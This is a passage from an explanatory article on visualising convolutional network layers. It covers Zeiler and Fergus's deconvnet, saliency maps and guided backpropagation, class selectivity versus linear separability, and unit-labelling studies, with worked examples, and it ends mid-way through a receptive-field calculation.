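# Visualising the layers of a convolutional network and testing whether deeper layers are more class-discriminative

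## How a convolutional network processes an image, and three questions to ask of a layer

A convolutional neural network, or convnet, is a computer model that passes an image through a stack of layers and outputs a prediction, usually the name of the object in the picture. Each layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input, and the network learns those filters from labelled examples. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) traces the design to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron, from around 1980, and to LeNet, a network for reading handwriting that Yann LeCun and colleagues proposed in 1998.

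Convnets became the standard tool for image recognition after the ImageNet competition of 2012, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a program's five most probable guesses. The winning entry, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks; a single network had an error of 18.2%. The design is now called AlexNet, and at the time nobody had a good explanation of how it worked.

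In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a close relative of AlexNet. They projected the activity of single units back to pixels, using a procedure called the deconvnet, and trained simple classifiers on each layer's output to see how well it separated the classes. They concluded that higher layers generally give more discriminative features. The preprint dates from November 2013, and the paper appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2014. Their network has only a few kinds of components, so it makes a good running example.

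### From pixels to class probabilities

The input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 7 by 7 by 3 weights (147 in all). The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant (the bias) to get a single number. It then shifts the filter two pixels along, a distance called the stride, and repeats the calculation. Each filter produces a 110 by 110 grid of responses, called its feature map, with one response for each position. One entry in that grid is a unit, and its value for a given image is its activation. All 12,100 units in a map share the same 147 weights, so a filter that responds to a pattern in one corner also responds to it anywhere else.

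Suppose a filter has positive weights in its left half and negative weights in its right half. The products cancel on a uniform grey patch. They add up to a large positive number on a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right, and to a large negative number on the reverse patch. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(x) = max(x, 0), then replaces every negative number with zero, leaving a map of where one kind of edge occurs.

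Max pooling then shrinks the map from 110 by 110 to 55 by 55. It takes windows of 3 by 3 units, spaced two apart, and keeps only the largest activation in each. This discards the exact position of each maximum, which makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the object. In the first two layers, a normalisation step also rescales activations relative to those in other feature maps.

Each later convolutional layer treats the stack of maps below it as its input image. The sizes run as follows.

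| Layer | Operation | Output | Numbers per image | Receptive field before pooling, pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | none |
| 1 | 96 filters of 7 × 7, stride 2, pooling | 55 × 55 × 96 | 290,400 | 7 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5, stride 2, pooling | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 27 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 75 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 107 |
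| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3, pooling | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 | 139 |
| 6 | fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| 7 | fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| Output | fully connected, softmax | 1,000 | 1,000 | whole image |

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. Ignoring normalisation, its width depends on the filter and pooling sizes and the strides. The filters in layer 1 are 7 pixels wide, and each later filter or pooling window of width k adds k − 1 times the spacing, in image pixels, between neighbouring units in its input. Pooling in layer 1 adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels and the filters of layer 2 add 4 × 4 = 16, so the receptive field of a layer 2 unit is 7 + 4 + 16 = 27 pixels wide. A layer 1 unit can therefore depend on a small piece of an edge at most, while the receptive field of a layer 5 unit is large enough to include a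 whole face.

Each unit in a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every number in the layer below, rather than a filter that slides across them. Layer 6 has 4,096 units and takes 9,216 numbers as input, so it has close to 38 million weights. The output layer computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A layer's representation of an image is the list of all its activations for that image.

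The weights start out almost meaningless, and training sets them. For each labelled image, the network computes its probabilities, and the loss function, cross-entropy, takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network in batches of 128, going through 1.3 million images 70 times, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

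The loss depends only on the network's final output, so it does not directly require layer 3 to separate dogs from cats. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that any separation of the classes in the middle layers is a by-product. Whether it occurs has to be measured.

### What could be seen before 2013

Each first-layer filter has a red, a green and a blue weight at every position, so one can rescale the weights and view them as a small colour picture. This picture shows the pattern to which the unit responds most strongly. Before the ReLU, a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, and among all patches of a given overall strength, the one that maximises the sum is proportional to the filter, as Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) note in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Krizhevsky and his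 co-authors printed AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters this way and found stripes of various widths and orientations, and coloured blobs.

This stops working at layer 2, where each filter has weights for 96 input maps, too many to display as colour channels. More seriously, a ReLU and a pooling step now come between the pixels and the unit, so its activation is no longer a weighted sum of pixels and no single patch represents it. Pooling alone makes the unit respond equally to several patches that have the same edge in slightly different places. Some researchers drew a second-layer unit as a weighted blend of the first-layer filters it connects to most strongly. Erhan and colleagues objected that the blend ignores the weaker connections and skips the nonlinear steps.

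That left two options. One was to run many images through the network and display those that activate the unit most. This is simple and uses real images, but it doesn't settle how many to show, what they have in common, or which part of each activated the unit. Erhan and colleagues proposed the other option, activation maximisation, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the input x, of fixed length ‖x‖ = ρ, that maximises the unit's activation. The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, takes a step along it, rescales the image to length ρ, and repeats until the activation stops rising.

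They tried it on unsupervised networks with three hidden layers, using 28 by 28 images of digits and 12 by 12 patches of natural scenes. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) later used both methods on one face-responsive neuron, showing the 48 test images that activated it most beside an optimised stimulus. It warned that selecting top images can fit noise and that optimisation can get stuck in a local optimum.

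Zeiler and Fergus criticised activation maximisation because it needs careful initialisation and because a single optimum reveals nothing about the range of inputs a unit responds to. The first criticism seems at odds with the result from the nine random starts, but those networks were much smaller, so the result may not carry over. The second is harder to answer. Their deconvnet instead starts from a real image that activated the unit and works backwards to the pixels responsible.

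Both older methods remained in use. In the same month as the Zeiler and Fergus preprint, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) ranked about 10 million image regions by how strongly they excited single units in the last pooled layer, and found units for people, text and arrays of dots. Activation maximisation is still used. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which studies a model that predicts brain responses, the predicted response of a face-selective area to an optimised image was roughly four times as strong as its response to a photograph of a face. The input that most excites a unit need not be one the network would receive in ordinary use.

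### Three questions about one photograph

One of the test images in the Zeiler and Fergus paper shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the network processes this image, layer 5 outputs 9,216 numbers. We can ask three different questions about these numbers.

*What excites this unit?* This question is about one number or one feature map, and the answer is one or more pictures. For the layer 5 map that responds most strongly to this photograph, the answer is the dog's face.

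*How easily can the class be read from this layer?* To find out, researchers freeze the network and train a simple classifier on all 9,216 numbers that the layer produces for each of many labelled images. They then measure the percentage of new images that the classifier labels correctly.

*How much of the image can be rebuilt from this layer?* Answering this also uses all 9,216 numbers together, but not the label. One tries to reconstruct the photograph from them and checks whether the result preserves the colour of the ball, the position of the dog and the background. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers of an ImageNet network, and even from its predicted class probabilities.

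The three questions are about different properties of a layer. The raw pixels allow a perfect reconstruction, since they are the image, yet when Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on the pixels that enter an ImageNet network, it got 99% of validation images wrong. Later layers cannot add information about the image, because of the data processing inequality. If Z is computed from Y alone, and Y from X, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. But later layers can put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file as hexadecimal code. The printout holds more information, but a person could recognise the danger only from the photograph.

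The opposite case would be a layer with a single unit, equal to 1 for Pomeranians and 0 for everything else. Its output would identify Pomeranians perfectly but contain almost no other information about the photograph.

Pictures of single units are not enough to answer either question. A unit that responds to dog faces in general cannot by itself distinguish a Pomeranian from a Pekinese, though the whole layer may do so easily. Information about the colour of the ball may also persist in units that nobody has visualised. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge in the published version that their method shows only one activation at a time, not the layer's joint activity.

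### Class-discriminative layers and class-specific units

The distinction that causes most trouble is between a layer that separates classes and a unit that stands for one. A toy layer with two units is enough to show it. Six images produce these activations, the first unit's value before the second's:

- dogs: (3, 1), (5, 3), (7, 5)
- cats: (1, 3), (3, 5), (5, 7)

With the first unit's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical, the dogs lie below the diagonal and the cats above it. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and decides by the sign of the result. Here, the first activation minus the second is +2 for every dog and −2 for every cat, so this rule classifies every image correctly. Two classes are linearly separable when a linear classifier can do this. With two units the boundary is a line, and with thousands it is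 a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in more dimensions. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this for a real network, where the clouds of responses to dogs and cats are tangled in the early layers but a hyperplane can separate them in the last layer.

The first unit alone takes the values 3, 5 and 7 for dogs and 1, 3 and 5 for cats, so no threshold on it gets more than four of the six images right. The layer is class-discriminative, meaning that a simple classifier can predict the class from its activations, but neither unit is class-specific, because neither responds mainly to images of one class.

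A proper test of the layer would need new images. In a space of N dimensions, a hyperplane can usually divide up to about 2N randomly placed points into any two groups, a limit that Cohen and colleagues use as a baseline. Layer 5 has 9,216 numbers, so its limit is about 18,000 images. A hyperplane could therefore separate a few thousand training images perfectly even if the layer's features were unrelated to their classes.

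Class-specificity has a measure of its own. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, take a feature map's average activation for each class and compute

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the average for the class that excites the map most and μ_rest is the average over the other classes (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The index runs from 0, for equal responses to every class, to 1, for a response to one class only. Both toy units score (5 − 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.25. A high score can mislead in the other direction: a unit that fires for one dog in a hundred and never for a cat scores practically 1, and a classifier relying on it would miss 99 dogs out of 100.

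In ordinary networks the two properties tend to grow together, so people confuse them. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found no class-selective neurons in the shallow layers of a trained network. About 5% of neurons in the third convolutional layer were quite selective, and most of the class-selective neurons were in deeper layers. Zeiler and Fergus call layer 4 "more class-specific" based on pictures of dog faces and birds' legs, and call higher layers "more discriminative" based on classifier scores. These are separate findings, and the pictures alone would not have shown how well a classifier would score.

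Researchers disagree about how far real layers rely on class-specific units. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) recounts that some report units that act as object detectors, while others stress codes spread over many units. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), for most object classes, the best single unit in the last hidden layer reached half the full layer's performance, but reaching 90% took many more units.

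Leavitt and Morcos went further by adding the average selectivity index to the training loss, which let them raise or lower selectivity while the network learned. In a network trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, they cut average selectivity about twentyfold, nearly to zero, and test accuracy fell by only about 2%. In another, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every model they tried. The networks were modest in size, and a unit that carries some information about many classes scores low on the index, so low-scoring units may still be useful. But a layer can evidently serve a classifier well with very few class-specific units.

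## Projecting one activation back to pixels, step by step

Zeiler and Fergus use a deconvnet to answer the first of the three questions, what excites a unit. It produces a picture the same size as the input image, showing the structures in the image that led to the activation. Zeiler and colleagues had introduced deconvnets a few years earlier to learn features without labels. This version does no learning and only runs signals backwards through the filters of a trained convnet.

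### The backward pass

1. Run the image forward through the network. At every max pooling step, record which position in each window held the maximum. These records are the switches.
2. Choose one activation in the layer of interest and set every other activation in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
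4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: apply the transposed versions of the layer's own filters, which gives a signal with the shape of the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the signal has the shape of the image. A layer without pooling skips step 3.

Max pooling has no exact inverse because the switches restore the position of each maximum, but the smaller values are lost. In the running example, layers 1, 2 and 5 have pooling, so one image produces 290,400 + 43,264 + 9,216 = 342,880 switches, each pointing to one of nine positions. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one unit can be the maximum of up to four of them. Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* gives a formula for this case that sums the values from all windows whose switches point to that unit.

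Zeiler and Fergus include step 4 because activations in the forward pass are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either.

In the forward pass, a filter turns a patch of the layer below into one number. Step 5 multiplies every weight in the filter by the number at that position and places the result in the layer below where the filter sat, adding values where results overlap. Flipping the filter vertically and horizontally and then sliding it over the signal gives the same result. The step doesn't use the biases. Despite the name "deconvolution", it does not generally undo a convolution, because it applies the transpose of the convolution matrix, which equals the inverse only in special cases. The 2013 preprint described the step as inverting the filtering, and the published version changed this to "approximately invert".

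For a unit in layer 5, the signal starts as a single non-zero number in a block of 6 × 6 × 256. Unpooling expands the block to 13 × 13 × 256, and the transposed filters of layer 5 turn it into 13 × 13 × 384, the shape of layer 4. Layers 4 and 3 have no pooling, so they only rectify and filter the signal. Layer 2 unpools it to 26 × 26 × 256 and filters it to 55 × 55 × 96. Layer 1 unpools it to 110 × 110 × 96 and filters it to 224 × 224 × 3, the shape of the image. No rectification follows this last step, so the picture contains both negative and positive values. The network subtracts the average training image from every input, so zero represents an average pixel rather than black.

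The switches come from a single input image, so the result resembles a small piece of that image, with some structures stronger and others missing. Zeiler and Fergus stress that these pictures are not samples from the model. The deconvnet only reworks an existing image and cannot draw new examples of what a unit responds to, as a generative model could. Each picture shows one activation, not the layer's joint activity.

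Descriptions of step 2 vary. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, keep the whole feature map and set only the other maps to zero. This mixes the responses from every position in the image, so the resulting pictures are not directly comparable with those of a single activation.

### Choosing the nine activations

A projection starts from an image, and a random image may barely activate the unit. Zeiler and Fergus therefore searched the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 images the network had not trained on. For each feature map, they took the nine strongest activations, projected each one separately, and printed the projections in a grid beside the image patches that produced them.

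Nine projections, rather than one, show some of the range of inputs that excite the map. If they show the same structure in different positions or poses, the map responds to that structure despite those changes. The image patches, included for comparison, usually vary more than the projections because a patch includes everything in the receptive field, while the projection emphasises the part that contributed to the activation.

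The search covers positions as well as images. A layer 5 map has 36 positions after pooling, so its nine strongest activations come from 1.8 million, about five in every million. The grid therefore shows little about moderate activations, which are far more common. In practice, one keeps a running list of the nine strongest activations for each map, with their images and positions, then reruns those images to obtain their switches. Allowing only one entry per image is sensible because neighbouring units see nearly the same patch, so one striking photograph could otherwise fill several places.

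In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, a student project at Berkeley, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) describe the routine for a more modern network with 50 layers. For each feature map, they searched the validation images for the strongest activations at any position. For each of these activations, they set the rest of the layer to zero, ran the backward pass, and cropped the image to the unit's receptive field. Near the edge of an image, part of the receptive field lies in the padding that the network adds around its input, so some of their pictures have wide grey borders.

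### Three rules for passing back through a ReLU

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published a related method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), a month after the deconvnet preprint. They used ordinary backpropagation to compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, and compared the two methods for each type of layer. For a convolution, the chain rule gives exactly the deconvnet's filtering step. For max pooling, it sends the signal to the position of the maximum, as the switches do. The two methods therefore treat convolution and max pooling the same way, but they handle the ReLU differently.

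Let y be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches the same ReLU from above on the way back. Three rules are in use:

- **Saliency map:** pass R if y > 0, otherwise pass 0.
- **Deconvnet:** pass R if R > 0, otherwise pass 0.
- **Guided backpropagation:** pass R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise pass 0.

The first rule follows from calculus. The ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive, which lets the derivative through, and slope 0 where its input is negative, which blocks it. The other two rules don't compute a true gradient. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the three rules by the information that determines what is blocked. Backpropagation uses activations from below, the deconvnet uses the signal from above, and guided backpropagation uses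 both.

Zeiler and Fergus had tried the first rule, rectifying with the mask from the forward pass, and found the pictures "significantly less clear". They report this in a footnote in the published version that is absent from the preprint. They also left out the normalisation steps of layers 1 and 2, which a true gradient would include. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this omission on AlexNet and found it made little difference.

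The choice of rule reflects a disagreement about what the returning signal represents. If it estimates the activations in the layer below, negative values make no sense and the deconvnet is right to remove them. But negative values are meaningful if the signal measures how sensitive the chosen unit is to each activation below, because they mark activations that lower the unit's own activation. Clearer pictures do not show which interpretation is correct, and Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the clarity comes from partly recovering the input image.

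As a procedure, the saliency map is short. Simonyan and colleagues take the score of one class before the softmax and run one backward pass to get a derivative for each colour value of each pixel. They drop the signs and keep the largest of the three values at each pixel, so the result is a single-channel map. Finally they average the maps from ten crops and reflections of the image. The justification is a linear approximation. Near the given image I₀, the score S behaves like

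S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of S at I₀,

so a pixel with a large entry in w is one where a small change has a large effect on the score. Nothing restricts the method to class scores, and the same backward pass works for a unit in any layer.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). The method blocks negative signals as well as inactive units, which removes the paths through which the image lowers the chosen activation and leaves only those that raise it. As a result, the picture no longer shows what would inhibit the unit.

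### A worked example with seven numbers

A one-dimensional network is small enough to follow by hand. The input has seven "pixels":

(0, 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, 5)

The first layer has one filter with weights (1, −1) and no bias. It subtracts each pixel from the one on its left, so it responds to a step down in brightness. Its six outputs are

y = (−2, 1, 1, −3, −1, −1)

and the ReLU turns them into (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Max pooling takes windows of two that do not overlap and resolves ties in favour of the first position. The pooled values are (1, 1, 0), and the switches point to positions 2, 3 and 5. The last window contained two zeros, so its switch comes from the tie rule alone. The upper unit has weights (2, −1, 1) and computes 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.

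Now the signal goes back. It starts as the unit's activation, 1, and passes the unit's own ReLU under all three rules. Multiplying by the transposed weights gives (2, −1, 1) at the pooled layer, and unpooling puts these values at positions 2, 3 and 5:

R = (0, 2, −1, 0, 1, 0)

The three methods are the same up to this point. Each then applies its own rule at the ReLU, multiplies the filter (1, −1) by each resulting value, and adds the products to the pixels. For example, a value v at position 2 adds v to pixel 2 and −v to pixel 3.

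| Method | Signal after the ReLU rule | Result at the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | (0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, −2, 0, 1, −1, 0) |
| Gradient | (0, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −3, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

We can check the gradient by changing one pixel. Raising pixel 3 from 1 to 1.1 shrinks the step down between pixels 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.9, and increases the step down between pixels 3 and 4 from 1 to 1.1. The upper unit becomes 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7, a fall of 0.3 for a change of 0.1, which matches the −3 in the table. A saliency map like those Simonyan and colleagues display would show the gradient's absolute values, (0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0).

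The deconvnet and guided backpropagation give −2 at pixel 3, and 0 instead of 1 at pixel 4. Both remove the −1 at position 3 of R, which represents the second step down, so neither picture shows that step, even though it lowers the unit's activation.

The deconvnet's result differs from the other two at pixels 5 and 6. The input rises there, from 3 to 4 to 5, so the filter found no step down and the third pooled value was 0. Raising pixel 5 slightly has no effect on the upper unit. The deconvnet still returns 1 and −1, a step down, even though the image rises there, because the upper unit has a positive weight for that window and the deconvnet rule ignores y. A step down there would increase the activation, and one would appear if pixel 5 rose by more than 1, but it played no part in producing the activation on this image. The location of the mark is also arbitrary. If ties went to the second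 position, the deconvnet would return (0, 2, −2, 0, 0, 1, −1), while the other two results would stay the same.

This error could occur only because no unit in the window was active. In other windows the maximum is positive, so the switch points to a unit with y > 0, and the deconvnet and guided backpropagation treat that unit the same way. Nie and colleagues give the same reason for why max pooling makes the deconvnet behave much like guided backpropagation. Layers 3 and 4 of the running example have no pooling, so there the deconvnet can send a signal through any inactive unit.

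### Networks without max pooling

Many later convnets shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions (strides of two or more) and have few or no pooling layers, so they have few or no switches. Springenberg and colleagues ran into this problem with a network that had 12 convolutional layers and no max pooling. Its top-1 error on ImageNet, the share of images for which its top prediction was wrong, was 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%.

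A deconvnet without switches needs no input image. It still produced recognisable patterns for the first three layers, but no sharp structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues attribute this to higher units responding to many different patterns, so that no single picture can represent a unit unless an input image selects one of its patterns. Guided backpropagation worked in every layer because it uses a record of which ReLUs were active, which ties the signal to the image much as switches would.

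To compare the methods, they replaced the strides with 2 × 2 max pooling after training, which supplied switches. Guided backpropagation gave equally good pictures with and without the switches, but the deconvnet failed completely without them. This comparison was a little unfair to the deconvnet because the network had not been trained with pooling, so they also compared the methods on a version of AlexNet that had. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

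Another option is to unpool without switches by putting each value at the centre of its window. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried this in a network with max pooling, combining two ways to unpool with four ways to treat the ReLU. Real switches made the pictures only slightly clearer. Rectifying the returning signal mattered more, and without it the edges of objects did not appear. Their examples suggest that, for a network without pooling, guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures than a deconvnet with improvised switches.

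### Strides and skip connections

Strided convolutions cause a second problem, which affects all three methods. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) show in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that when the filter width is not a multiple of the stride, the copies of the filter overlap unevenly and some positions receive more of them than others. In the running example, layer 1 has 7 × 7 filters and a stride of 2, so each pixel lies under three or four copies in each direction, and 9 to 16 in total. In AlexNet's first layer, which has 11 × 11 filters and a stride of 4, the total ranges from 4 to 9.

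The result can be a faint checkerboard unrelated to the photograph. A regular pattern whose period matches a stride in the network is therefore poor evidence about what a unit responds to. When Odena and colleagues optimised images by gradient, they found that shifting the image between steps reduced such patterns. The nearest equivalent for a single backward pass is to project several slightly shifted copies of the image, undo the shifts and average the results. This works better for a class score than for one unit at a fixed position, because shifting the image may move the feature that activated the unit to a neighbouring unit's position.

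Residual networks (ResNets) add skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the block's output. The original deconvnet has no step for this addition, but the chain rule provides one. The signal goes back along both routes, and the two results are added at the block's input. With this rule for addition, the rules for affine layers, max pooling and ReLUs cover everything a ResNet needs, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note. Affine layers multiply by fixed weights and add constants, which is also what batch normalisation does after training. Chu and colleagues used guided backpropagation on a 50-layer ResNet, and Grün and colleagues used it on a 101-layer one.

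Where a ResNet shrinks its feature maps, the skip connection contains a 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2. When projecting back, three out of four positions therefore receive nothing through that route, so grid patterns are likely. Inside a group of blocks with maps of the same size, the skip connection adds map 60 of one block to map 60 of the next, so it makes sense to compare their pictures, as Chu and colleagues did. Between groups, the number of maps doubles and the map numbers no longer correspond.

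### Software and display

Current software treats the deconvnet as a gradient computation with a different rule at the ReLU. Captum, a library for PyTorch, implements it this way as *Deconvolution* and also has a version for a single unit inside the network. In Captum's source code, both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation replace negative values in the returning signal with zero, but guided backpropagation first applies the usual derivative of the ReLU, which the deconvnet discards. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, offers guided backpropagation by temporarily swapping the network's ReLUs for modified ones.

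Captum can override only ReLUs written as separate modules. If the network calls ReLU as a plain function, or uses a different activation function such as GELU, the override has no effect there, and the program returns an ordinary gradient labelled as a deconvnet result without an error message. This mistake is common, and the seven-number example is a convenient test for it because the three methods should give different answers. Captum also starts from a derivative of 1 rather than from the activation itself. For a unit with positive activation, this only multiplies the whole picture by a constant, but the constant matters when comparing the strength of several pictures.

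Projections contain positive and negative numbers of any size, which must be rescaled to a fixed range for display. Stretching each picture from its minimum to its maximum is simple, but one extreme pixel can make everything else look grey. Mahendran and Vedaldi pass the values through an S-shaped function and set its scale from a low quantile, which limits the influence of outliers and keeps zero at mid-grey. Scaling each picture separately, with any formula, hides the difference between strong and weak activations, so it helps to print the activation beside the picture.

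Scaling can also change where the signal in a picture appears to be. When Mahendran and Vedaldi renormalised one projection to bring out its faint values, signal appeared across the unit's full receptive field, including margins that had looked empty. The same caution applies to published figures. Zeiler and Fergus increased the colour contrast in their pictures of features during training, and they attribute the compression artefacts in their main figure to a 30-megabyte limit on submissions.

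## What the pictures showed at each layer, and how they were checked

Zeiler and Fergus printed grids of nine projections for a random selection of feature maps in layers 2 to 5. The higher the layer, the larger and more recognisable the things in the pictures:

- Layer 2 maps respond to corners and to other combinations of edge and colour.
- Layer 3 maps respond to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text.
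- Layer 4 maps vary a good deal and come closer to particular classes. One responds to dog faces, another to birds' legs.
- Layer 5 maps respond to whole objects in quite different poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

The projections for one layer 5 map reveal a shared feature that is hard to see in its nine image patches. The patches seem to have nothing in common because each has a different object in the foreground, but the projections leave out the objects and show the grass behind them.

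These descriptions are the researchers' own summaries of what they saw. Yu, Yang and colleagues found a similar progression in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). They placed image patches side by side if they produced similar activations across a whole layer, rather than in a single map. In a middle layer of a 16-layer network, neighbouring patches shared a texture or simple shape, such as fur, water or slanting lines. In the last convolutional layer, neighbouring patches showed the same kind of object, such as cars, insects or dog faces.

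### Counting what units respond to

*Network Dissection* (2017) counted the feature maps that detect recognisable concepts, rather than relying on visual impressions. The method uses images in which people have marked every pixel belonging to an object, part, material, texture or colour. For each feature map and concept, it divides the number of pixels where the map is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. A map counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeds 0.04. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated layers 1 and 2, while layer 5 had more detectors for objects and parts.

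*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) applied the same measure to a deeper network that classifies scenes. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, compared with 28 two layers earlier. The number of part classes hardly changed, going from 25 to 22.

Both results fit the 2013 descriptions, but a 4% overlap is a low threshold. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* examined the units with the highest overlap for buses in three networks. These units responded more strongly to buses on average, but not reliably enough to detect them. People's labels for units are also less dependable in the lower layers. Human raters in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) labelled layer 5 units most consistently and had more trouble with textures.

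The most sceptical count comes from *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016), which tested whether filters in a version of AlexNet could locate 105 annotated parts, such as a horse's leg or a car's wheel. To help the filters, the researchers adjusted the predicted boxes to fit each part and searched for the best combination of filters. Even so, only 34 parts emerged, mostly large or distinctive ones such as heads, torsos and wheels. The researchers then asked people to look at each filter's ten strongest activations for each class of object. On average, 7% of filters responded to a part of that class and about 10% to something else, such as a colour, but most responded to nothing that people could name.

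The earlier pictures may have given a stronger impression that filters respond to nameable parts because of which filters people looked at. The network relies mostly on about nine filters to recognise each class, and 40% of those responded to a nameable part. Someone looking for important filters would therefore find nameable ones far more often than their share of all filters suggests.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) got a much higher figure in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They showed people the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, and in about 60% of units a single theme fitted more than three quarters of the images. The choice of images probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Zhou and colleagues chose the images with the strongest responses overall, while Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took the top ten for every class, including classes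 to which a filter responds weakly.

### Why the strongest responses can mislead

Of the 60 images that most excite one unit in layer 6 of AlexNet, 59 show monarch butterflies. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* found that these 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch images that the network classified correctly, and that 72 of the 1,241 produced no activation at all. The unit probably responds to some feature that is common in pictures of monarchs but often absent, yet a grid of its top nine images would almost certainly lead a viewer to call it a butterfly detector.

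Top images can also make a description too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a unit that fires for pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires for the first three. If we check a description only against those three, "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect score, because the other three images are left out. Intersection over union takes them into account, and gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

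Papers use different names for the share of top images that fit a description, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Oikarinen and colleagues call it "recall", because they treat the description as a prediction of when the unit fires. The butterfly study calls it "precision", because it treats the unit as a detector of the class.

Nine images may also be too few. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gave an AI model between 2 and 50 top images per unit and asked whether one coherent feature explained them. The estimates began to stabilise at around 20 images. More top images would not solve the butterfly problem, though, since that unit passed with 60. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead measures the correlation between a description and the unit's activation across all inputs, including those that produce weak responses. The 2013 grids support statements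 such as "this map's strongest responses are to dog faces", but they don't show whether the map responds to most dog faces.

### What the architecture forces and what training adds

Some of the progression from corners to objects would occur whatever the network learned, because higher units receive input from a larger area. The earlier calculation gave widths of 7 pixels for layer 1 and 27 for layer 2. Units in that layer sit 8 pixels apart, so its pooling step adds 2 × 8 = 16 pixels and leaves the pooled units 16 pixels apart. The 3 × 3 filters of layers 3, 4 and 5 then add 2 × 16 = 32 pixels each:

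- layer 3: 27 + 16 + 32 = 75
- layer 4: 75 + 32 = 107
- layer 5: 107 + 32 = 139

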